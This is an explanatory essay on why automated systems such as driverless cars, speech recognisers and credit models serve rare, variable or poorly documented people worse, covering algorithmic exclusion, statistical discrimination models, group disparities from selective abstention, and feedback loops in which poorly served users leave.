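# How automated systems end up serving whoever is easiest to model

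## What makes a person or a case hard to model

Many automated systems work by prediction. A driverless car predicts where the people around it will be in a few seconds, a speech recogniser predicts which words someone said, and a credit model predicts whether an applicant will repay. Such systems often work best for people whose movements, speech or finances resemble most of the examples engineers used to build them. People who are unusual, changeable or poorly documented often get worse service, and sometimes none. People disagree about how general this pattern is and how much of it comes from real technical difficulty.

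Automated systems may have considerable trouble with people whom a neighbour who knew them would probably understand easily. One example is a cyclist who waits beside a car at a red light, rolls forward early, then gets off and walks the bicycle over the crossing. Another is a man with dysarthria, an impaired control of the speech muscles, who asks his phone in slow, slurred words to call his sister. A third is a casual worker who takes cash from four employers in March, earns nothing in April, and then applies for a loan.

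### Four sources of difficulty

A person or a case is hard to model when a system needs a lot of effort or money to predict it well. The difficulty comes from rarity, variability, missing records and the expense of sensing. The cyclist, the speaker and the worker each face a different mix of these problems.

Some cases are hard to model because they are rare, and rarity is the easiest cause to measure. When the driverless-car company Waymo released a public set of its sensor recordings, *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reported 6.1 million labelled vehicles and 2.8 million pedestrians in the 3D data, but only 67,000 cyclists, from repeated sightings along 620 tracks. The release is old and doesn't show what Waymo's cars learn from today, but cyclists are a small part of traffic in most American cities. People walking with bicycles are rarer still, and *Outlier bias*,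 a study of how image classifiers handle kerb ramps, counts them among the outliers that such models have failed to recognise. Two standard collections of dysarthric speech, TORGO and UA-Speech, hold only 8 and 15 dysarthric speakers, according to *CANDOR* (2026), which describes a new corpus of 2,057 and argues that a lack of data holds back progress more than a lack of modelling ideas. Rarity doesn't explain why casual workers are hard to model, since millions of people earn their living that way.

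The worker, the cyclist and the speaker with dysarthria are all hard to model because they vary. An income that swings from month to month gives a model little to extrapolate from. Bicycle paths are hard to predict because bicycles move like vehicles and manoeuvre like pedestrians, according to *Great GATsBi* (2025). Dysarthria has spastic, flaccid, ataxic and several other forms, which distort sounds in qualitatively different ways, according to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025). A recogniser built from one group of dysarthric speakers therefore often performs poorly on the next, which *Zero- and One-Shot Data Augmentation for Sentence-Level Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) attributes to differences in pronunciation.

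Collecting more examples of a rare group can fail to help when its members differ from one another. In *We Count*, a talk at a workshop on machine learning and the web, Jutta Treviranus recalls testing models for automated vehicles in 2015 with a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards. Every model chose to drive on. After the developers added a great deal of data about wheelchair users, the models made the same choice with more confidence, because most wheelchairs go forwards. The talk illustrates the problem well, but it is weak evidence because it names no models and gives no figures.

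The casual worker is hard to model mainly because of missing records. In *Algorithmic exclusion* (2023), the economist Catherine Tucker distinguishes sparse records from fragmented ones. A person without a smartphone, a credit card or a payroll job leaves few records. Another person may have many records that nobody can link, because firms match them by a "key" such as a name, an address or a phone number, and the match fails when people move house or lose a number. Almost 35 million American phone numbers change hands each year. Information can also be lost when people prepare the data. Treviranus points out that analysts sometimes delete unusual data as noise to improve performance. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, found that at least one street dataset, LLVIP, labels cyclists as pedestrians, so a system trained only on those labels cannot learn to tell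 the two apart.

Some people and cases are also hard to model because collecting and labelling the data takes effort or money, or puts someone's privacy at risk. Driverless cars often rely on LiDAR, a laser scanner that returns a cloud of points in three dimensions, and people have to label those clouds laboriously by hand. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) reports that no public benchmark yet offers such labels for several kinds of vulnerable road user as seen from a bicycle. With dysarthria, the effort falls on the speaker. The single volunteer in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) read aloud at home for 92 hours, with considerable breaks because recording was so tiring. Sometimes the person being modelled has to pay. One American company charges tenants $5 a month to report their rent payments,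 according to Tucker's *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (2025). Sharing data can also threaten privacy. Philippa Duell-Piening argues in Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026) that disabled people are often easy to re-identify in a dataset because they are unusual, and that many have legitimate reasons to withhold information.

### How engineers train, test and limit a system

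Training uses examples with the right answer attached, which for a speech recogniser are recordings paired with the words spoken in them. The program repeatedly produces a transcript, measures how far it is from the right one, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. Engineers then test it on examples they kept out of training, because a system can do well on cases it has in effect memorised. In the 92-hour project, the researchers set aside the first 1.1 hours for the final test and the next 1.1 for checks during development, and trained on the remaining 89.8. The volunteer was reading fairy tales throughout, so the test measured how well the system transcribed fairy tales being read aloud. The researchers gathered 8.8 hours of everyday speech only later, when the volunteer used the system in an app and corrected its mistakes.

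The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. One error of each kind in a ten-word sentence gives a rate of 30 per cent.

Training normally reduces the average error across everyone in the data, and developers tend to report an average too. Suppose 95 of every 100 speakers have a word error rate of 5 per cent, the other five have a rate of 60 per cent, and all speak the same amount. The average is 7.75 per cent, which looks respectable, but the worst-group error, the rate for the group the system serves worst, is 60 per cent.

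Developers also declare a system's operating limits, meaning the places, conditions and users for which it is fit. Engineers of driverless cars call these limits the "operational design domain". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in a British standards vocabulary, defines the term as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". Under guidance from the University of York, developers who cannot demonstrate safety within the limits may need to narrow them. This is prudent, but it also lets a company whose cars cope badly with cyclists justify avoiding the streets where people cycle.

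A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems in 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that a vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human, and must keep monitoring it in use. How much this helps cyclists depends a good deal on whether anyone separately compares how the vehicle and a human driver perform around them.

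### Wrong output, no output, out of scope

A system can fail someone by giving a wrong output, as when a phone calls the wrong person or a car's software predicts that a cyclist who is about to turn will go straight. Anyone can find such errors by comparing outputs with the truth, provided the test includes people like those affected.

A system can also give no output because its confidence is low or its data are missing, which engineers call abstention. The share of people or cases that do get an answer is the system's coverage, and it can be low. Tucker describes a study in which researchers recruited 35,000 panelists and asked data brokers, the firms that compile profiles of consumers, to predict the panelists' age and gender. Of fourteen brokers, the one with the most predictions covered 14,342 people and the one with the fewest covered 346. A high rate of abstention can make a system's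 reported error look lower, because the hard cases aren't counted.

Some systems' operating limits exclude people from the start. Regulation 157 of the UN Economic Commission for Europe covers cars that keep their lane without further commands from the driver, and only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists. The standards body ASAM contrasts such motorway systems with slow urban shuttles, whose limits may include both groups. A motorway system does cyclists no harm, but years of safe motorway driving provide no evidence of how safely it would drive around them. In speech recognition, the limit is often language. *CANDOR* includes 194 dysarthric speakers of Akan, Ga, Luganda, Swahili, Tamil and Slovak, but the recogniser used in its baseline tests supports none of these languages, so these speakers would be out of scope even without dysarthria.

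### Algorithmic exclusion

Tucker uses the term algorithmic exclusion for "failure or harm arising from insufficient input data". She compares it to a GPS receiver in a tunnel. Even with a perfect map and excellent software, the receiver cannot show the driver which lane to take or how far away the exit is, because it has no signal to locate the car.

The equation *Y = Xβ + ε*, which Tucker borrows from textbook statistics, shows how exclusion differs from biased output. *Y* is the outcome to predict, such as repayment of a loan. *X* is the data the system has about a particular person, *β* is the set of weights it has learned from other people, and *ε* is whatever remains unexplained. Biased output usually comes from *β*. For instance, a hiring model may favour graduates of four-year colleges over those of community colleges, and so perpetuate an old difference in opportunity. Exclusion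 comes from missing data in *X*, and even ideal weights don't help an applicant whose *X* is blank.

The casual worker clearly fits this definition, because a credit algorithm that needs five years of formal income history cannot assess someone who has none. The man with dysarthria mostly does not, because the microphone captures his *X* in full. The system fails him because engineers estimated its weights from too few voices like his, which Tucker explicitly sets aside as a different problem. Exclusion therefore covers only part of what makes people hard to model. Tucker's own examples do not always fit the definition either. One is an American vaccine-allocation program that relied on survey data known to undercount renters and minorities, where the fault lay in the population figures rather than in any individual's missing records.

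Tucker argues that imputation, which estimates missing values from similar people, cannot fill every gap, because some people have no row in the dataset. She adds that many real systems, including those of companies close to the credit bureaus, skip imputation and return nothing. She also concedes that missing data can protect people, such as those with reason to fear state surveillance. She therefore wants lawmakers to treat exclusion as a harm in its own right only where a prediction would benefit the person.

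### Rival explanations

Poor service can have causes that have little to do with prediction. The market may be too small, customers may have too little money, designers may be prejudiced, records may reflect prejudice, or perhaps nobody bothered to check.

The effect of difficulty is hard to separate from the effects of market size and money, because firms weigh them together. Difficulty determines the cost of serving a group, and the group's size and wealth determine the return. Treviranus blames the 80/20 rule, one popular version of which tells managers to ignore the difficult 20 per cent who take up 80 per cent of the effort. Separating the causes requires comparing people who are equally hard to model but differ in wealth, such as a wealthy immigrant with no local credit history and a poor applicant with an equally thin file. If lenders' systems reject both as readily, the missing records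 explain the rejections. Non-profits and governments provide another test, because they don't need to make a profit. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, observe that these organisations' algorithms fall short too, and that recommendation systems need many observations and so favour popular options over niche ones. This is evidence against profit being the only cause, though public bodies also have budgets.

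Prejudice should produce a gap between people whose records are equally full and regular. A tester can look for it with matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. If the gap disappears once the records match, the difficulty of modelling is the better explanation, though prejudice may have made the records worse earlier. Tucker relays an informal remark by lending researchers that Black borrowers' files had more misspelt names and missing addresses.

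If an easy fix works, the problem was neglect rather than difficulty. A dataset that lumps cyclists with pedestrians can be fixed by relabelling, without any scientific advance. Similarly, if a few hours of recordings would close most of a gap in speech recognition accuracy, the developer can hardly claim that the speakers were too hard to model.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) gives a more exact test of difficulty, which splits a group's error into bias, variance and noise. Statistical bias comes from a model too rigid to fit the group, and a more flexible model reduces it. Variance comes from which examples happened to be in the training set, and more examples reduce it. Noise is variation that the available data cannot explain, so only a new kind of information will reduce it. A thousand more loan files of the same sort will not help, but a record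 of rent payments might. To apply the test, researchers train the system on increasingly large samples and plot the group's error, which tends to follow the curve *a·n^(−b) + c*, where *n* is the number of examples from the group and *c* is the floor. A curve that is still falling suggests that the group is rare in the data, while one that has flattened at a high level suggests noise or an unsuitable model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the floor is hard to estimate from small samples, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) adds that noise has to be measured against the best possible classifier, which researchers rarely have.

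Counting a group's examples in a dataset is a poor substitute for this test. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained image and text classifiers on eleven mixtures of two groups, varying one group's share from 0 to 100 per cent while keeping the total number of examples constant. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on pictures from one source when it had trained on none from that source. Their explanation is that a group's share matters when the model already represents the two groups as very different, and hardly matters otherwise. None of the experiments involved speech, traffic or credit, but they are reason enough not to assume that a group is served poorly because it has few examples in the data.

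### What different kinds of evidence can show

A gap in error between groups can have more than one explanation, even when it is measured well. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the best possible predictor will generally perform unequally across groups whose circumstances differ. Unequal performance can therefore occur without carelessness, and equal performance does not prove that a system is fair, particularly when the data misrepresent the people concerned.

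Mathematical models can show that a mechanism would produce neglect under stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold anywhere. Controlled tests measure gaps well, but only for the systems and volunteers tested, and reading set sentences aloud is very different from phoning a relative. Crash reports and lending records cover real use on a large scale, but they omit people who gave up on the system or were shut out by its limits. Interviews can reach those people, although a few dozen interviews cannot establish how common a problem is. An official inquiry may obtain internal documents that no researcher would see, but usually only about a failure bad enough to have caused a scandal. Trials of remedies come closest to separating the causes. If extra recordings of a speaker make the transcripts accurate, the shortage of recordings was at least part of the problem.

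## Mathematical models of neglect: average error, noisy records and refusals

A developer who spends a limited budget on whatever lowers the average error most can neglect a group of users without disliking them or even knowing they exist.

### Why lowering the average can favour the larger group

Suppose that 95 per cent of a speech recogniser's users have an error rate of 4 per cent, and the other 5 per cent have a rate of 50 per cent. Weighted by the size of each group, the average is

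*average error = 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 50% = 6.3%*

The developer can make only one of two improvements. Cutting the larger group's error rate from 4 to 3 per cent lowers the average by 0.95 points, while cutting the smaller group's from 50 to 35 per cent lowers it by only 0.75 points. A developer who goes by the average will therefore help the larger group by one point rather than the smaller group by fifteen. Because the larger group is 19 times the size, the smaller group's improvement has to be more than 19 times as big to lower the average more.

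This choice makes sense if all errors are equally bad. If 10,000 users each make one request, helping the larger group prevents 95 errors, while helping the smaller one prevents 75. The argument for helping the smaller group is that errors do more harm when they fall repeatedly on the same people. A phone that mishears every other word is useless, while one that mishears a word in 25 is a minor nuisance. But this argument is weaker if a phone that mishears 35 per cent of words is also useless.

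The example also assumes a particular price for each improvement, and early improvements for a small group are often cheap. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled a group's error as

*group error = σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ*

where *n_g* is the number of training examples from the group, *n* is the number from everyone, *δ* is a floor, and the other letters are constants. Each extra example helps less than the one before. Rolf and colleagues proved that if the constants are the same for every group, the training set with the lowest average error contains a larger share of the minority than the population does. With *p* = 1, a group's best share of the training set is proportional to the square root of its share of users, so the 5 per cent should supply almost 19 per cent of the examples. In a training set that mirrors the population, one more example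 from the small group would lower the average 19 times as much as one more from the large group.

On these assumptions, a developer who cares only about the average should make an extra effort to record unusual speakers. Something similar has happened with facial recognition. After an audit called *Gender Shades* found high error rates for some groups, companies collected more data on those groups and often improved the overall accuracy of their systems as well, according to Rolf and colleagues.

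The result can reverse if the small group's examples cost more. When *p* = 1, the developer should still over-sample the group as long as each of its examples costs less than 19 times as much as an ordinary one. When *p* = 0.5, the limit is only about 4.4 times. Clips of ordinary speech from the web cost a company almost nothing, so recordings that dysarthric volunteers make at home, with frequent rests, could easily exceed either limit. The result also fails if extra examples from the group don't help, as in some of the X-ray experiments by Alloula and colleagues.

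Minimising average error can also hurt a small group when one simple rule has to serve everybody. A traffic signal, for example, might use a single estimate of how long people take to cross the road. If 95 per cent take 10 seconds and 5 per cent take 20, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is 10.5 seconds. That is half a second too long for most people and 9.5 seconds too short for the slow walkers, and timing more pedestrians would not reduce these errors. A sensor that could tell the two groups apart would eliminate them by letting the signal use a separate estimate for each group.

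### Which errors more data can remove

The slow walkers suffer from statistical bias. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, a group's error is the sum of its bias, variance and noise, so the gap in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in those three terms. For yes-or-no predictions, the terms are weighted, because an unstable model is sometimes right by luck when its typical prediction is wrong.

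Two groups can have the same error for different reasons. Suppose each has 400 training examples and an error of 28 per cent. One group's error follows the curve *5·n^(−0.5) + 0.03*, where *n* is the number of examples, so most of it comes from having few examples, and it drops to 8 per cent at 10,000 examples. The other group's error follows *0.6·n^(−0.5) + 0.25*, so it is still 25.6 per cent at 10,000 examples.

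Chen and colleagues also proved that if two groups differ in noise, even the best possible model will have unequal error rates. A developer can equalise them only by finding new information or by making the model worse for somebody. The proof applies only to what the system currently measures, so a lender who has never asked about rent cannot cite the proof to show that some applicants will always be unpredictable.

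Their experiments found both kinds of error. A model that used 32,561 census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 missed 44.8 per cent of the high-earning women and 38.8 per cent of the high-earning men. This gap shrank by 40 per cent when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, and the fitted curves suggested that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2 per cent of high-earning women and 15.7 per cent of high-earning men, possibly because the recorded facts explain men's salaries in those jobs better. Finer job categories might reduce that difference. For book reviews, by contrast, the curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the gap between male and female authors.

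Small groups did not always do badly. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up 3.4 per cent of the sample and white patients made up 70.8 per cent. In the census data, estimated noise was higher for men than for women, although the model missed more of the high-earning women.

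The curves may be unreliable. Alloula and colleagues tried to fit similar ones and found that small changes in the data altered them substantially, so they used straight lines instead. They also found that, contrary to common belief, extra examples did not consistently help most where a group was scarce in the model's earlier training or where the model initially performed badly. Chest X-rays of patients with support devices made up less than a fifth of the earlier training data, yet increasing their share in later training brought no improvement. A developer would do better to collect a modest extra sample and measure its effect than to trust a curve fitted to a few hundred cases.

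### Noisy records and cut-offs

Lenders and employers rarely observe what they want to know about a person. They see a signal, such as a credit score or a test mark, which reflects the person's true quality plus some random error. Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, used this idea to explain how an employer without any dislike of a group might still treat its members differently from others with the same score. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out the model more fully. The best estimate of a person's true quality is

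*estimate = mean + r × (signal − mean)*

where the mean is the average for the person's group and *r* is the reliability of the signal:

*r = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of error)*

Reliability ranges from 0, when the signal carries no information and everyone in the group gets the group's average, to 1, when the signal is perfect and the estimate equals it.

Suppose two loan applicants both score 700 and come from groups that average 600. The lender approves anyone whose estimated quality is at least 660. One applicant has a full file with a reliability of 0.8, so the estimate is 600 + 0.8 × 100 = 680, and the lender approves. The other has a patchy file with a reliability of 0.4, so the estimate is 600 + 0.4 × 100 = 640, and the lender refuses. An applicant with a full file needs a score of 675 for approval, and one with a patchy file needs 750.

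The lender's logic is sound, because people with patchy files who score 700 have an average true quality of 640. Some of them are much better than that, but the lender cannot tell which ones from their files.

The position of the cut-off matters a lot. The table shows the share of each group that the lender approves, assuming true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 in both groups.

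| Lender's cut-off | Approved with full files (*r* = 0.8) | Approved with patchy files (*r* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 540 | 91.0% | 97.1% |
| 600 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 660 | 9.0% | 2.9% |
| 700 | 1.3% | 0.08% |

At a cut-off of 660, people with full files are about three times as likely to get a loan as people with patchy files, although 11.5 per cent of each group truly deserve one. At 700 they are about sixteen times as likely. But a lender with a cut-off of 540, which turns away only the worst risks, approves a larger share of people with patchy files than of people with full ones. A poor score of 500 becomes an estimate of 520 for someone with a full file and 560 for someone with a patchy one, because the lender attributes more of the patchy file's bad score to chance. In this model, noisy records hurt a group only where the decision-maker is choosy. This is more likely with scarce jobs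 than with basic bank accounts, which most applicants get.

The high cut-offs resemble a contest for a few places. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes Cornell and Welch's model of such a contest. In that model, as the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that the group with the clearer signals takes every job approaches one.

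Phelps's model does not produce an average pay gap by itself, as Aigner and Cain pointed out. If employers hire everyone and pay each worker their estimated productivity, the best workers with noisy signals get too little and the worst get too much, and the two effects cancel out. A gap in average pay needs something extra. One possibility is a cut-off below which nobody gets hired, which Aigner and Cain thought more relevant to college admissions than to most jobs. Another is that employers dislike uncertainty. In that case they deduct a penalty from the estimate:

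*penalty = k × (1 − r) × variance of true quality*

With a variance of 2,500 and *k* = 0.02, the penalty is 10 points at a reliability of 0.8 and 30 points at 0.4. The group with noisier records now earns less on average, even though both groups are equally able.

Aigner and Cain doubted that this penalty was large in practice. Big firms can spread the risk over many workers, and the least cautious employers would bid up the wages of anyone underpaid. A large penalty would also create a market for better tests. They concluded that statistical theories probably explain little of the discrimination in labour markets. Their reasoning relies on competition, so it is weaker where applicants face a single benefits office or where most lenders buy the same score.

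Noisy records may also create real differences between groups that began as equals. In a model by Lundberg and Startz, which Fang and Moro summarise, workers decide how much to spend on training before they look for a job. The best amount to spend is proportional to the reliability of the signal employers see, because employers discount improvements they cannot see clearly. Workers whose signal has a reliability of 0.4 spend half as much as those with 0.8, so they become less skilled.

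All of these results assume that errors average out to zero and that the decision-maker knows each group's mean and reliability. An employer who knows that a test understates one group's ability by a constant amount can add that amount back, as Aigner and Cain note, so a known, constant error is less of a problem than an unreliable test. An automated lender may not detect that some files are patchy. If it treats every file as having a reliability of 0.8, it will approve anyone who scores at least 675. Patchy files produce more extreme scores, both high and low, so 17 per cent of people with patchy files would pass, against 9 per cent of people with full files. Those with patchy files would often pass because of errors in their favour, and more of them would presumably default.

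In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2019) proved that adding the same amount of noise to everyone's data can lead to unequal errors between groups, even with infinite data on both. For example, a population might average 600 while a group making up 5 per cent of it averages 700. If a system ignores group membership and pulls every signal a fifth of the way towards 600, its estimates will average 20 points too low for the small group and only about one point too high for everyone else. On three real datasets, Khani and Liang found that noise widened the gap only where the groups had different distributions.

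To make a patchy file more reliable, a lender needs more information about the same person. Suppose the applicant whose file has a reliability of 0.4 could supply several equally poor signals with independent errors, averaging 700. Two signals would raise the estimate from 640 to 657, still too low for approval, but three would raise it to 667, which is enough. Six together would be as reliable as one good file. Records of rent, phone bills and utility payments might work this way, but only if their errors are independent, and one month without wages could damage all of them at once.

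### Refusing the hard cases

A system can decline to make an estimate instead of making a poor one. Suppose it answers 98 per cent of requests correctly for 900 easy users and 60 per cent for 100 hard ones. With one request each, it gets 882 + 60 = 942 right out of 1,000, an accuracy of 94.2 per cent. If it refuses the 100 hard users, it gets 882 right out of 900, and its reported accuracy rises to 98 per cent although nobody gets a better answer. The refusal prevents 40 wrong answers but also withholds 60 right ones. This may be better for the hard users if they have a good alternative, such as a doctor who reads the X-rays that the system declines, but worse if they have none.

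The example assumes that the system can recognise hard cases. In practice, most systems that abstain calculate their confidence in each answer and refuse when it falls below a threshold, a method called selective classification. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested it on five public datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, choosing ones in which models were known to rely on misleading cues. The X-ray task was to find pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients nobody has diagnosed or treated.

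On all five datasets, accuracy on the answered cases rose as the model refused more cases, but the worst-served group often gained less than others or became less accurately served. In photographs sorted by hair colour, that group's accuracy fell as refusals increased. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent when the model answered only half the cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77 to 95 per cent. On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

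Jones and colleagues also compared each model with an imaginary one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them without regard to group. Any refusals will change each group's accuracy, and the imaginary model shows how much change to expect from refusals that ignore group. The real models did substantially worse than the imaginary ones for the worst-served group.

The trouble comes from confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues define the margin of an answer as the model's confidence if the answer is right, and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. With a threshold *t*, the model refuses every case whose margin lies between −*t* and *t*. Its accuracy on the rest is

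*accuracy = P(margin ≥ t) ÷ [P(margin ≥ t) + P(margin ≤ −t)]*

Suppose one group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is right 84 per cent of the time without refusals and 96 per cent of the time with a threshold of 1. Now suppose a second group's margins have the same spread but a mean of −0.25. For this group, the model is right 40 per cent of the time without refusals but only 32 per cent with the same threshold, because mistakes make up a larger share of the confident answers that remain. The model also answers only 33 per cent of the second group's cases, compared with 52 per cent of the first group's.

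Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric curves including the bell curve, raising the threshold keeps increasing accuracy for a group that starts above 50 per cent and keeps reducing it for one that starts below. A further proof covers lopsided curves that lean in the direction that reinforces the trend. Neither proof covers two of the five datasets, where the worst group started above 50 per cent but its curve leaned the other way. That group's accuracy first rose and then fell.

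They also worked out when a group that starts with more errors can do at least as well as it would under refusals that ignore group. If all groups start with accuracy above 50 per cent, the ratio of the worse group's share of borderline cases to the others' must be at least the ratio of their error rates. The 100 hard users above have 40 per cent errors against 2 per cent for the easy users, so their density of answers at zero confidence would have to be at least 20 times as high. The model would need to be extremely unsure about the hard users, and it often isn't. If the two groups' margins follow bell curves of the same shape, with one shifted towards error, the worse group does no better than under group-blind refusals at any threshold, and usually does worse.

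These are strong results about accuracy, but they come from datasets picked because models fail on them, so they don't show how often the problem occurs elsewhere. Jones and colleagues also found that when they first trained the model to protect the worst-served group, refusals helped every group, though this training required knowing who belonged to which group. They left the fairness of the refusals themselves to later work.

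### Who gets refused

Some of that later work looked for a better refusal rule. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) builds fairness constraints into the rule, and argues that a classifier can then be both fair and accurate if its users accept enough refusals. But a rule that is fair in its errors can still answer some groups less often than others. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for keeping every group's error below a set limit, and acknowledges that a group with a high underlying error rate will always get fewer answers. With a limit of 10 per cent, the system could answer all 900 of the easy users above. Even if it could pick out its own mistakes perfectly, it could answer at most 66 of the 100 hard ones, 60 correctly and 6 wrongly.

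Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured this difference in coverage for three models that classify pictures by matching them with written descriptions. They used a dataset from the earlier study that shows birds against land or water, and set the confidence threshold so that the models answered about 80 per cent of pictures. Coverage of the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. The confidence score was the gap between the match scores of the model's top two answers, which tended to be larger when the bird and the background agreed.

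Using only the strength of the best match cut the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error among answered pictures by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, of everyday objects in six settings, the same change raised the error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one of the models, adding random noise to the original score would have worked at least as well. Sahoo and colleagues proved that coverage is equal at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group, which is difficult to achieve if some groups really are harder to classify. Their groups were backgrounds, and they warn against drawing conclusions about people.

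Refusals can be fairly even among real people. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that use pupils' past answers to predict whether they will get a question right. When the models refused about 20 per cent of predictions overall, they refused between 19 and 22 per cent for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender, and close to 20 per cent at every level of ability. The rate rose with age, from 15–18 per cent in the younger years to 22–29 per cent in the older ones, most likely because older pupils get harder questions. Weak pupils were no harder to predict than strong ones, so the models did not refuse them more often. This suggests that low performance alone does not make people hard to model.

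*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that rules based on confidence penalise small subgroups just for being small. It proposes judging a small subgroup using the larger ones that contain it, and refusing only when the evidence rules out any consistent prediction. This would reduce refusals caused by a shortage of examples, but it may poorly serve people who, like the wheelchair user who travels backwards, differ from the larger group.

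The effect of a model's refusal to predict depends on who decides instead. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) consider a lender whose staff see a model's prediction only when the model is confident. Applicants with thin or noisy credit histories would more often go to manual review, where they may wait longer and depend on one loan officer's judgement. Two equally creditworthy people would go through different procedures because the model's training data included fewer people like one of them. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010. They prefer to show staff every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, but concede that this might not improve decisions. The lending case is hypothetical, so it shows a legal risk, not how often lenders do this.

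An institution could also exploit the technique by citing uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve, a risk that *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls "strategic abstention". The paper offers a partial check, which divides an abstaining system's shortfall into components that include noise, the limits of the model and a poor ranking of which answers to trust. If most of the shortfall comes from the ranking or the model, the institution could have fixed it, and its claim that these customers are inherently unpredictable is hard to believe.

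## Mathematical models of change over time: users who leave, and people and streets made more predictable

If a developer trains a system only once, the harm is limited to serving some people badly. Repeatedly retraining it on data from its current users can also drive those people away, which leaves the developer with even less data about them.

### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this feedback loop in rounds. In each round some users give up because of the system's errors, newcomers arrive, and the developer retrains the system to minimise the average error over everyone now using it. Each group changes size according to

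*next size = current size × share who stay + newcomers*

where the share who stay falls as the group's error rises. The simplest assumption is that the share who leave equals the error rate.

Suppose a speech recogniser has 900 users with an error rate of 5 per cent and 100 with a rate of 40 per cent. Nobody new joins, and in each round the share of each group that leaves equals its error rate. After one round, 900 × 0.95 = 855 of the larger group remain, and 100 × 0.6 = 60 of the smaller. The smaller group has shrunk from 10 per cent of users to 6.6 per cent. The average error has fallen from 8.5 to 7.3 per cent, although the recogniser hasn't improved for anyone. If the next version gives less weight to the smaller group and that group's error rate rises to 45 per cent, another round leaves 812 and 33 users, and the smaller group's share falls to 3.9 per cent.

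Newcomers slow this decline but may not prevent it. If a group's error rate stays constant, its size settles when arrivals match departures, which happens when it equals the number of newcomers per round divided by the error rate. With 45 newcomers a round in the larger group, 5 in the smaller, and error rates of 5 and 40 per cent, the groups settle at 900 and about 12. The smaller group makes up a tenth of those who try the recogniser but ends up as 1.4 per cent of its users.

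Even a system that starts out equally good for everyone can go this way. Hashimoto and colleagues found a condition under which an equal start is unstable, so that any small imbalance grows. For *k* groups of equal size and equal error, the start is unstable if

*trade-off > k × share who leave ÷ sensitivity*

The sensitivity is how steeply the share of users who stay falls as error rises. The trade-off is how strongly a small change in the mix of users, followed by retraining, can raise a group's error. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the groups' error gradients. The result requires a strongly convex error measure, such as squared error. High turnover makes the starting mix more stable, because newcomers arrive in equal numbers from each group and keep restoring the balance.

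In the simplest example, half the users want the output −1, half want 1, and the system must give everyone the same number. An output of 0 is fair, with a squared error of 1 for everybody, and the trade-off is 4. If the share who stay is *e*^(−error), 63 per cent leave each round and the sensitivity is 0.37, so the right-hand side is 2 × 0.63 ÷ 0.37, or about 3.4. Since 4 is more than 3.4, the fair output won't last. If one group becomes 1 per cent larger and the other 1 per cent smaller, the output moves towards what the larger group wants, and the imbalance grows by about a tenth in the next round. With absolute error instead of squared error, the best output jumps to the number the larger group wants as soon as that group is ahead by one person, whatever the pattern of loyalty among users.

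Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that was initially accurate for two groups of 1,000. In most runs, random fluctuations were enough to make its accuracy for one group fall rapidly after about 300 rounds. A company that retrains every month would take 25 years to complete 300 rounds, and would probably replace the whole system before then.

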